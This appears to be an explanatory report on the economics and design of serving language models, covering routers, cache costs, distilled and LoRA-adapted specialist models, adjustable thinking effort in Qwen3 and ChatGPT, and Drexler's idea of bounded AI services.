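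The best evidence for routers comes from *LLMRouterBench*, in which Li and colleagues found that the best routers could match GPT-5's accuracy for up to 31.7% less money, or exceed it by up to 4%. Choosing randomly between GPT-5 and a less accurate model can't do this, because it always lowers accuracy. The leading method, Avengers-Pro, sorts queries into clusters and needs no neural-network training of its own. But Li and colleagues used the test results to pick the cheapest setting that matched GPT-5's accuracy, so an operator who has to choose a setting beforehand may save less. They also trained the router on questions from the same datasets, where matching by topic works well.

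Other reported savings are harder to interpret because they aren't compared with the results of picking a model at random. In *RouterArena*, CARROT and vLLM's router cost about 35% less than the best model available to them and lost less than 2% of its accuracy. Amazon reports savings of about 30% from routing within a model family, according to *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*.

As a rough estimate, if the weak model costs almost nothing, sending it 35% of requests at random saves 35% of the cost and loses 35% of the difference in accuracy between the two models. Random routing would therefore also lose less than 2% if the weak model were less than about 5.7% worse than the strong one. Saving 35% at that loss is impressive when the weak model is much worse, but a customer who can buy a model like Gemini 3.7 Flash can get the same result without a router.

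### Switching models mid-conversation

A router for long conversations or agents also has to account for losing the cache when it switches models. The cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at each of the model's layers, and the model uses them to process later tokens. Another model can't use these numbers because it has different parameters and often a different number of layers.

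In the earlier example, switching a 50,000-token conversation from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 raised the input cost of the next turn from one cent to ten. A 500-token answer adds 1 cent for Opus and 0.5 cents for Sonnet, so the switch makes that turn 8.5 cents dearer. Even if Sonnet could reread the conversation for free from then on, it would save at most 1.5 cents per turn, and the switch would need at least six more turns to pay off. (This ignores any new text that the user adds.)

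Haiku 5.5 is so cheap that it can read all 50,000 tokens of the conversation from scratch for half a cent, less than it costs to have Opus reread them from its cache. Switching to Haiku for an easy step therefore saves about 1.5 cents immediately. But if Opus's cache has expired by the next hard step, having Opus read the conversation again costs 20 cents. The cost of a model in the *λ* rule then depends on which models answered the earlier turns and how long ago. A router that treats every request separately doesn't take this into account.

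## Small specialist models and how they are made

Haiku 5.5 is a small generalist that can attempt almost any request. Many other small models do a single job, often where users don't see them. They sort messages by topic, screen them for danger, rank search results, extract names and amounts from text, turn scanned pages into structured documents, or complete lines of code while a programmer types. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models, describes such work as narrow and repetitive. A safety classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, and a step in an agent's work is often a single tool call in a fixed format, so neither needs most of what a large model has learned.

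One device can hold hundreds of these models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) counted 320 model files on a test device running iOS 26.1. The Apple models it examined include a 19-megabyte model that completes code and others that sort mail, filter text messages and predict battery charging.

### Examples from Nvidia and Apple

*NVIDIA Nemotron-Parse 1.1* (2025) describes a model with 885 million parameters that turns images of pages into text and tables. It also labels each block of text with its position and type. Nvidia calls the model's accuracy on public benchmarks competitive, and offers a variant that uses fewer tokens per page and runs 20% faster with little loss of quality. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router*, Nvidia cites this parser as an example of a small model that can do work otherwise sent to a frontier model.

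The 0.7-billion-parameter parser in *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) outperformed two general models, GPT-5.2 and an open model with over 300 times as many parameters, but trailed four newer specialist parsers. Specialist models may therefore compete more closely with each other than with general models.

Apple instead built one small general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters, trained to work with 2 bits per parameter. The parameters take up about 0.75 gigabytes, compared with 6 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits. Apple reported that the model matched or beat open models of similar size in public benchmarks and human evaluations. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) rates it above Gemma-3-4B and about level with Qwen-3-4B.

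In 2026, Apple announced a new generation of models that includes another 3-billion-parameter model and a 20-billion-parameter model that uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Apple distilled the whole family from Google's Gemini models.

### From task to working model

Suppose the software company with the support assistant wants a small model to sort incoming messages into billing questions, plan changes, technical faults and legal threats. It could proceed as follows:

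1. **Choose the task.** It should be frequent, narrow and easy to check. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, suggest logging an agent's model calls and grouping similar ones to find tasks that recur.
2. **Gather inputs.** Belcak and colleagues recommend 10,000 to 100,000 examples, with personal data removed. tianpan.co's *Fine-Tuning Is Usually the Wrong Move* (2025), a practitioner's article, cites research by Meta in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were often enough to teach format and behavior, though not new facts.
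3. **Have a teacher label them.** At one cent per message, a large model can label 20,000 messages for $200.
4. **Filter.** The company removes invalid labels and messages that the teacher labels differently on a second attempt. It also adds examples of rare categories such as legal threats.
5. **Train.** The small model, called the student, learns to reproduce the remaining labels.
6. **Test.** People should label the test messages, because a test based on the teacher's labels would count the teacher's mistakes as correct.
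7. **Monitor.** Staff check a sample of live messages and use the errors to retrain the model when customers start asking about new things.

A model can have a good average score and still be useless. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that checks call transcripts at a cost 46% to 76% lower than that of using general models through an API. It correctly judged whether a call passed or failed in 90.6% of 53 test cases, but it answered "pass" every time and so missed all five failures.

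On another check, adding 20 artificial examples of difficult cases removed every error. But with only 53 test cases, a model with a true error rate of 5% would have about a 7% chance of a perfect score.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A single label leaves out much of what the teacher has learned. A classifier computes a score *zᵢ* for each label *i* and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student on these probabilities. They first made them more even with a temperature *T*:

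*qᵢ*(*T*) = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The ordinary setting is *T* = 1. Here are invented scores for a message about an unexpected charge after a plan change:

| Label | Teacher's score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Plan change | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| Technical fault | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

A plain label would show only that the message is about billing. The probabilities also show that it is more like a plan change than a technical fault. At *T* = 1 this information has little effect on training because the smaller probabilities are close to zero, but a higher temperature gives it more weight.

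Let *pᵢ*(*T*) be the teacher's probabilities, *qᵢ*(*T*) the student's, *y* the correct label and *w* the weight given to correct labels. The student minimizes

(1 − *w*) × *T*² × [−Σᵢ *pᵢ*(*T*) log *qᵢ*(*T*)] + *w* × [−log *q_y*(1)]

The first part of the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and the second shrinks as the student gives the correct label a higher probability. The first part is enough when the correct labels aren't known. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the second part. Raising the temperature weakens the first part's effect on training by a factor of roughly *T*², so the first part is multiplied by *T*² to compensate.

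In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities at *T* = 20. Part of the improvement may come from reduced overfitting, since the smaller network, unlike the large one, had no other protection against it.

In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the correction using the test results, so the figure is somewhat inflated, but the student had clearly learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

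### Learning from the teacher's written answers

A language model writes one token at a time, so a student trained to match its teacher's probabilities needs the teacher's probability for every possible next token at every position. The two models normally also have to split text into tokens the same way. If a provider keeps the probabilities secret, its customers can train a student only on the text the teacher writes.

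Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed a way of learning from written outputs for machine translation. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability *P* for every complete answer *t* to an input *x*, by minimizing

−Σₜ *P*(*t* | *x*) log *Q*(*t* | *x*)

where *Q* is the student's probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, far too many to add up. As *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) explains, the method replaces the sum with the teacher's most probable answer *t̂*, or the best one that a search can find, and minimizes

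−log *Q*(*t̂* | *x*)

A small model can be trained in the ordinary way on example answers written by a teacher model. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey, calls this hard distillation. It uses "soft distillation" for training the small model to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

Suppose the teacher gives "refund" a 55% probability of being the next word and "credit" 40%. In soft distillation, the student learns that both are reasonable. In hard distillation, it trains only on "refund", so this example treats "credit" as no better than a nonsense word.

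Written answers are practical, however, because a developer can produce them once, store them, delete the bad ones and train several students on the rest. But a student may copy mistakes that the developer missed, and it gets no practice in refusing dangerous requests unless the examples include refusals.

### One base model with many adapters

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a particular task. If it changes every parameter, each specialty needs its own copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small correction, now called an adapter. If *W* is a table of parameters in one layer, the adapted layer uses

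*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has *n* rows and *m* columns, *B* has *n* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *m* columns. The adapter then has *r*(*n* + *m*) parameters instead of *nm*. A small *r* limits the ways in which it can change the layer's output, but adapting a trained model to one task often needs only a few.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses adapters of rank *r* = 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical width for a weight matrix. For a square matrix of that width, the adapter has 65,536 parameters, 256 times fewer than the matrix's 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues trained up to 10,000 times fewer parameters for GPT-3 than full fine-tuning requires. Across four models, their method matched or exceeded the quality of full fine-tuning.

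A developer can add *BA* to *W* before using the model, which then runs as fast as before. Keeping the adapters separate requires a little more computation but lets one base model switch between specialties. Ten copies of a 0.75-gigabyte phone model would take up 7.5 gigabytes, whereas one copy with ten 60-megabyte adapters would take up 1.35 gigabytes. Apple's 2025 software lets app developers train such adapters. An adapter is trained to adjust one particular set of parameters, so its owner normally has to retrain it when the base model changes.

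### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose the message sorter costs $5,000 to build and $0.0005 per call, while a general model costs $0.01 per call. The sorter saves $0.0095 per call, so it recovers its build cost after about 526,000 calls ($5,000 / $0.0095).

Retraining and monitoring delay that point. Let *n* be the number of calls per month, *g* and *s* the prices per call of the general model and the specialist, and *u* the monthly cost of upkeep. The time to recover the $5,000, in months, is

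5,000 / [*n*(*g* − *s*) − *u*]

The next table assumes upkeep of $300 a month. Its second column leaves upkeep out.

| General model's price per call | Calls to break even, without upkeep | Time at 50,000 calls a month | Time at 500,000 calls a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.010 | 526,000 | 29 months | 1.1 months |
| $0.005 | 1.1 million | never | 2.6 months |
| $0.002 | 3.3 million | never | 11 months |
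| $0.001 | 10 million | never | never |

Price cuts of this size happen. Haiku 5.5, for example, costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5. A company making 50,000 calls a month would need more than two years without a large price cut to recover its money.

The specialist's price of $0.0005 also depends on keeping its processor busy. A graphics processor rented at $2.50 an hour costs $1,800 over 30 days whether or not anyone uses it. At 50,000 calls a month, that is $0.036 per call, more than the general model costs. Adapters can help by letting many specialists share one processor.

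Some advertised savings are too small to matter. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a medical system that runs on a small model for $0.0072 per case, compared with $0.0110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $0.0128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper calls the difference material at 10,000 cases a year, but the small model would save only $38 a year over Claude and $56 over Gemini.

A small specialist model can be worth building for its accuracy even if it never saves money. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a test from Walmart, reports that a small fine-tuned classifier sorted survey responses by topic with an F1 score of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.79. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The human labels used for training cost an estimated $11,000 at 2023 prices, while GPT-3.5 could process 10,000 responses for $16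 to $44. A teacher model could now produce training labels for much less money, but the labels would include its mistakes.

The owner of a fine-tuned model can't always choose when to retrain it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its self-serve fine-tuning service will stop accepting new jobs on 6 January 2027, even from existing customers. Models already tuned there will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. The software company Tessl links the decision to frontier models that reduce the need for fine-tuning. A company that tunes an open model on its own computers can keep using it but has to maintain it.

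### The case for small models in agents

Belcak and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, argue that small models should handle most language-model calls in agents. They count a model as small if it runs on a common consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. Their main arguments are:

- An agent's prompts restrict a general model to a small part of what it can do.
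- Agent software needs answers in one exact format, which a small model can learn through fine-tuning.
- Each call to the large model leaves a record that can help train its replacement.
- Running a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

Some researchers would use small models by default and call large ones sparingly. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) takes the same position and reserves large models for the hardest cases, such as complex reasoning and safety-critical judgments.

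The cost argument is weaker than the ratio of 10 to 30 suggests, because that ratio is close to the difference in model size, and large mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Belcak and colleagues also estimated that small models could replace 60%, 40% and 70% of the large-model calls in three open-source agents. They based these estimates on how each agent uses its models and did not report running the agents with the smaller models.

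They also consider the objection that a large model of the same generation will always be better at any language task. They reply that fine-tuning can make the small model reliable enough, that it can do more reasoning within the same budget, and that agents break hard problems into simple steps. This shows how a small model could be good enough, but the large one might still be better after the same fine-tuning.

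Belcak and colleagues concede more to the objection that one shared large model is easier to keep in use than many specialist models. They write that "the jury is still out" on which arrangement is cheaper, although they expect infrastructure costs to keep falling.

Nvidia's page of replies to the paper contains one letter, from Alexei Novikov in July 2025. He pointed out that some people see a single reasoning model as an alternative to an agent built from many steps. Peter Belcak agreed that this view had gained ground, but replied that small models could reason too.

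In *Rethinking Scale*, Xinlin Wang (2026) tested open models below 10 billion parameters alone, as single agents with tools, and in teams. Single agents gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams added cost for little gain.

### Recent comparisons with general models

Specialists do best when a task has fixed categories and plenty of examples. *Exstill* cites an 8-billion-parameter model trained to select from more than 10,000 software tools, which outperformed a 402-billion-parameter general model. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested relation extraction, the task of finding facts such as who was born where. On general text, their fine-tuned model with 0.5 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.83, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66.

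The general models received only a minimal prompt with no examples, while the small model had trained on each benchmark's way of labelling. Christou and Tsoumakas attribute the result to this training and don't claim that small models are better in general. They tested the specialists only on the kind of text used in training.

Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, show that a specialist model can fail badly when the words it usually relies on are removed. They asked models to identify which of four mental-health forums a Reddit post came from, then deleted words such as "anxiety" and repeated the test. The table gives F1 scores for anxiety posts.

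| Model | Original posts | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MentalBERT, 110 million parameters, fine-tuned | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no fine-tuning | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no fine-tuning | 0.846 | not tested |

The word "anxiety" or a variant appeared in 69% of anxiety posts, and the fine-tuned Qwen model had apparently learned to rely on it. Without such words, the model found only 42% of the anxiety posts and tended to choose depression, the most common label. The share found by the much smaller MentalBERT fell only half as much, so fine-tuning a small model need not make it this dependent on particular words. MentalBERT had trained on about three times as many posts, which may have helped.

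Luna handled the missing words best, but about 15% of its answers matched none of the four labels, an error that a classifier with a fixed list of labels can't make.

Hinton and colleagues warned in 2015 that specialist models overfit easily. They started each of their image specialists from a generalist model's parameters and took half its training examples from outside its specialty. The message sorter could likewise train on some unusual messages and escalate those it cannot classify.

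Cheap general models are a stronger alternative to specialists than the most expensive general models are, because a company can use them to save money without collecting examples or retraining anything. In *AgentFloor* (2026), the open 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 performed about as well as GPT-5 on 30 tool-use tasks, without task-specific training. Each completed task cost about one-fifteenth as much as with GPT-5 when Gemma ran on a desktop computer, and about one-third as much when it ran on a rented processor.

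*Small but mighty* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article by the law firm CMS, reports that new general models have often quickly overtaken specialist models in fields such as medicine and law. It suggests that models tuned to one firm's own work may keep their advantage longer. Developers of general models usually don't have that firm's records. However, a cheaper model can still remove the savings from using a specialist. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends returning to a general model once the specialist's remaining advantage is worth less than a year's upkeep.

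## One model with adjustable thinking effort

Since 2025, several developers have trained single models that can either reply immediately or write out long reasoning first, so a product can offer both quick and careful answers without keeping two models. Adjustable thinking effort has replaced some of the routing between models, most visibly in ChatGPT.

The model's parameters are the same at every setting. Each token takes about the same amount of computation, so the model can use more computation on a hard question only by writing more tokens. The extra tokens help because each new one can build on intermediate results already written.

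### Training on both kinds of answer

In February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announced what the company called the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Anthropic argued that reasoning should be part of a general model, just as people use one brain for quick replies and deep reflection. Users could switch extended thinking on or off, and developers could also cap it at any number of tokens up to 128,000. Both modes cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and thinking counted as output. A 300-token answer therefore cost about half a cent in output without thinking and about 8 cents with 5,000 tokens of thinking. Using all 128,000 thinking tokens would have cost $1.92.

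The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains in more detail how such training works. Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its team trained the largest Qwen3 models in four stages after the initial training on text:

1. **Examples of reasoning.** The team collected problems with checkable answers, removed those that an older model could solve without reasoning, and trained the new model on a small set of worked solutions.
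2. **Practice on hard problems.** The model then learned by reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.
3. **Fusion.** The team trained the model on a mixture of reasoned and direct answers. It took the reasoned answers from the model's own successful attempts at the first-stage problems. The direct answers covered coding, translation, creative writing and other everyday uses.
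4. **Broader practice.** A second round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, and also rewarded the model for thinking only when told to.

A user can turn thinking on or off by adding a short text flag to the prompt, and in a long conversation the model follows the latest flag. Software can also enforce the choice. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen3 normally reasons inside a marked block before it replies. To turn thinking off, the software inserts an empty block at the start of the answer, and the model continues with the reply. The direct answers in the third training stage contained the same empty block, so the model had learned to reply directly after it.

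To enforce a token budget, the software interrupts the reasoning at the limit and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far because time is short. The Qwen team did not train the model to do this, but reports that the ability emerged once the model had learned both modes. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to switch between modes by distillation from the larger ones, which took about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process.

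Within any budget, the model partly sets its own effort, because it writes the marker that ends the reasoning. A developer can train it to stop sensibly by rewarding correct answers and subtracting a small penalty for every token, which plays much the same role as *λ* in a router. This doesn't always work in small models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes reasoned until they ran out of space and never answered. The researchers had to impose a limit of 32,000 tokens, and they suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning. Larger models in both families stopped much more reliably.

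### How much accuracy the extra thinking buys

The Qwen team tested the largest Qwen3 model in thinking and non-thinking modes. The settings differed slightly between modes, but far too little to explain the large differences in results.

| Test | Direct answer | With thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 24.7 | 81.5 | +56.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37.7 | 80.3 | +42.6 |
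| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.3 | 70.7 | +35.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.9 | 71.1 | +8.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.2 | 98.0 | +6.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.2 | 83.4 | +0.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 96.1 | 95.6 | −0.5 |

Thinking helps most on problems with many steps that depend on one another. It makes almost no difference to following instructions or to open-ended requests, which are closer to what most people ask a chatbot.

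On easy questions the extra tokens can be wasted. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Thinking caught up with direct answers only when the token cap reached 2,048, and it then used an average of 744 tokens per problem, compared with 153 for direct answers. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B got 96.1% of its answers exactly right on one task without thinking and 97.6% with it, a gain the researchers judged not worth the time and computation.

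A harder test gives a different result. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B reached 63% accuracy with thinking, using 11,394 tokens per question, and 24% without it, using 4,062. Each additional correct answer took about 18,800 extra tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that is about 19 cents, so thinking is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth at least that much to the operator.

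Thinking can lower accuracy when the token limit is tight. *The Coupling Tax* tested Qwen3-8B on school mathematics with a cap of 256 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. The model scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 18.0% when it thought first, and 98.6% of the thinking responses hit the cap. The few that finished were all correct, so the reasoning was sound but the model had no room left to answer. Qwen's budget method avoids part of this problem by reserving space for the answer. A developer who only limits total response length to save money would do better to turn thinking off as well.

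Turning thinking off is also different from leaving it on and allowing no thinking tokens. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared the two on questions about images and video. When the prompt asked for thinking but the software supplied an empty thought, several models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two Gemma 4 models, were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than with thinking off. In that setup, the model can't benefit from reasoning, and it also doesn't get the prompt it learned to associate with direct answers.

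More thinking does not improve every part of a task at the same rate. *Sanzaru* (2026) had teams of models play a game about a bomb in which teammates know different things. Qwen-3.8-Flash played 216 games at each of three settings:

| Thinking | Games won | Teams that never acted |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 20.4% | 71 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 30.6% | 36 |
| No limit | 59.7% | 51 |

With limited thinking, more teams acted in time, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. Only unlimited thinking raised the success rate sharply, even though more teams failed to act at all. A developer who had tested only the first two settings might have concluded that thinking helped little here.

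### Qwen splits the two modes and joins them again

The Qwen team dropped its hybrid design after three months. In July 2025 it released separate versions of its largest Qwen3 model, one for direct answers and one for reasoning. Nebius (2025), a company that hosts the models, quotes the team as saying that it had consulted the community and would train the two separately "so we can get the best quality possible". Qwen's documentation also cites further research and lists large improvements in the direct version, including in instruction following and mathematics.

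Joint training can plausibly lower quality, because examples of short and long answers pull the same parameters in different directions. It can also make the modes less distinct. Qwen3-8B used 4,062 tokens with thinking turned off, far more than a short answer needs. But the July models were also newer than the April one, so other training changes may explain some of the gain.

Separate training didn't improve everything. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison gave the new reasoning model his usual test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle. Its drawing was worse than its non-thinking counterpart's, even though it had carefully planned where each part should go. Qwen has since returned to the hybrid design. *S1Arena-MM* ran the Qwen3.5 models and Qwen3.8-27B both with and without thinking, and Qwen3.8-27B takes its effort level from an extra line in the prompt. The split therefore looks like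 a judgement about one generation of training methods rather than proof that the modes can't share a model.

### ChatGPT's router and the move to a slider

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (7 August 2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router chose based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it might need, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on users' behavior and on measured correctness. When users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" models took over. OpenAI planned to merge these abilities "into a single model" in the near future.

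GPT-5's launch went badly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router was down for much of the day, which may have made the model seem less capable, according to 9to5Mac (2025). He promised to show users which model was answering and to let them choose. Manual choices returned alongside the router within days, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

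Altman also said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). These are shares of people, so they don't measure how many requests went to the reasoning model or how much those requests cost. They do suggest that most people had never used the old menu to ask for more reasoning.

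Some users suspected the opposite, that OpenAI was using the router to move expensive requests to cheaper models. Altman's figures make it unlikely that the router reduced the use of reasoning overall. But some people may still have had worse service, such as subscribers who used to pick a reasoning model for everything and now sometimes got the fast one.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They now got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected thinking themselves. Accounts of the reasons differ:

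- **OpenAI's stated reasons.** The release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* says the change was made "to maximize choice". OpenAI also told WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the ordinary chat experience.
- **An unnamed source.** A person familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning could take minutes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays this from WIRED's reporting.
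- **Journalists' inference.** Gizmodo and The Decoder both point out that the change saves OpenAI money. That is very likely true, but neither cites anyone at OpenAI who gives it as the motive.

The first two explanations are compatible, since people who dislike waiting may both complain and leave.

Paying subscribers kept the router for longer, but by March 2026 they had to turn it on in a settings menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that the same model now gave Plus and Pro users both instant and deeper answers, with a slider for the amount of thinking. OpenAI said it made the change for consistency, so that raising the effort would feel like giving the model more time, and the tone and style would stay the same.

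On 14 September, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from instant answers to reasoning, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, which give no reason. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

### Two models with a router, or one with a slider

The router has the cost advantage whenever its fast model is also a small one, because adjusting effort changes the number of tokens but not the price per token. At the list prices given earlier, a request with 2,000 input tokens and a direct answer of 500 tokens costs 0.9 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol and 0.045 cents on GPT-6 Luna. No effort setting on Sol can close that twentyfold gap. For the same 0.9 cents, Luna could process the input and write about 17,600 tokens of thinking and answer combined.

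If separate thinking and non-thinking models would be the same size, one hybrid model is cheaper to run. An operator with separate models has to reserve chips for each, and one set may stand idle while the other is overloaded. The Qwen team gave the cost and complexity of running separate models as a reason for combining them.

A large model at low effort starts its reply quickly but usually writes each word more slowly than a small model. At high effort, users have to wait in either design. OpenAI has tried to shorten that wait with GPT-6, which can begin its answer while still thinking or using tools, and add to it later.

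A single model can keep its cache when the effort setting changes, an advantage over switching models, which loses the cache. This works only if the setting doesn't alter the beginning of the conversation, because the stored numbers for each token depend on everything before it. Changing a thinking flag in the instructions at the top forces the model to process the whole conversation again, but putting the flag in the latest message leaves the cache intact.

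A single model is also easier to keep consistent in tone, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. OpenAI claims that its slider achieves this, but that claim describes a design goal, and Qwen's experience shows that sharing parameters can reduce quality.

Testing is simpler because developers no longer have to check whether a router picks the right model. A broken router also can't degrade the whole product, as it did on GPT-5's first day. Each effort setting still needs its own tests, though, because accuracy can differ by more than 50 points between them. A company can also change the settings without releasing a new model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company reduced two levels of thinking time for GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster responses. It accidentally reduced the Extended level too, and didn't restore it until 4 February.

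A single model name may cover more than one model. OpenAI tuned one version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and ran it only in ordinary chats. Codex, its coding product, and Work, its agent for longer tasks, used another version.

### Choosing a size and an effort

Even with adjustable effort, OpenAI still uses cheaper and more expensive model sizes. When Plus and Pro users got the slider on GPT-5.6 Sol, free and Go users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna with a button marked Think. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* calls Luna the lightweight of the family and Sol the heavyweight. In October, OpenAI replaced both in chats with GPT-6 versions of the same sizes, and the highest reasoning option, for Pro users, ran on the still larger GPT-6 Astra. Pro users who choose that option therefore also switch to a larger model, while for everyone else the subscription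 largely determines the size.

Some settings combine model size and thinking effort. On 26 October OpenAI said that certain subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort among the presets in Work, in place of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. The two may cost about the same to run and be good at different things. A router can choose between them by treating each combination of model and effort as a separate option with its own predicted quality and cost.

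Without a router, someone or something else has to choose how much the model thinks. Users know best how much an answer matters to them, but they often can't tell in advance which questions need reasoning. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users chose a reasoning model on a given day. That share may now be higher, because a Think button is easier to understand than the confusing old menu. Even so, most requests will probably use the default, which the operator sets. OpenAI therefore has the same conflict of interest as an operator who sets *λ*.

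### Effort and safety

Extra thinking could make a model safer or less safe. It could help the model detect that a harmless-looking request is dangerous, but it could also improve the model's answer to a dangerous request that it fails to refuse.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the fast and reasoning versions of a product can behave differently. In 2025 its router sent some conversations with distressed users to reasoning models. That October, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant and reported that it now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. This shows that a developer can improve fast answers through training rather than relying on longer thinking. The comparison involved two separate models and one sensitive subject, so it doesn't show how a single model's refusals change as the effort rises.

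The evidence is firmer that effort changes what a model can do. In August 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry and applied its stricter biological safeguards to that model specifically. A hybrid model uses the same parameters for its quick answers and its stronger abilities. The largest Qwen3 model scored 24.7% on AIME 2025 in its direct mode and 81.5% with thinking on, so testing only the direct mode would have missed the higher score available to users. A test for dangerous abilities can miss them in the same way unless it runs at the highest effort users can select. Tests of refusals also have to cover the low settings, since most people will use those.

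## Whether this is evidence for specialized AI services

Adjustable thinking effort has removed one reason to run several models, but developers still sell models in several sizes, and many products use more than one. At first sight, these products look like an early version of the specialized services that Eric Drexler described in 2019.

### Drexler's account

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started from how developers produce AI systems and the tasks these systems perform, whereas earlier writers on superintelligence had usually pictured a single mind-like agent that pursues goals as an ideal decision-maker would. He describes advanced AI as many services with bounded tasks. Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples. A bounded task has a defined result, and the work ends once the service delivers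 it. The task may still be very hard, such as translating between a hundred languages better than any person could.

Some of the services would do AI research, such as preparing training data or testing new models, and together they would develop further services. As they took over more of this work, AI could improve faster and faster without any single system rewriting itself. Shah notes that the services could surpass human abilities before a single general agent existed. Drexler allowed for agents, which he described as "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in a wiki entry by Pablo, 2022), but he denied that progress depends on them.

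Drexler predicts that developers can reach very high ability across nearly all tasks by adding and improving services, without needing a general agent. He also recommends this path, because a service with a defined task is easier to test, limit and replace than an agent with open-ended goals. What companies build can test the prediction but provides little evidence about the recommendation, because developers might build general agents for profit even if bounded services would be safer. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several months of discussion with Drexler, calls the idea important but is skeptical of many of his conclusions.

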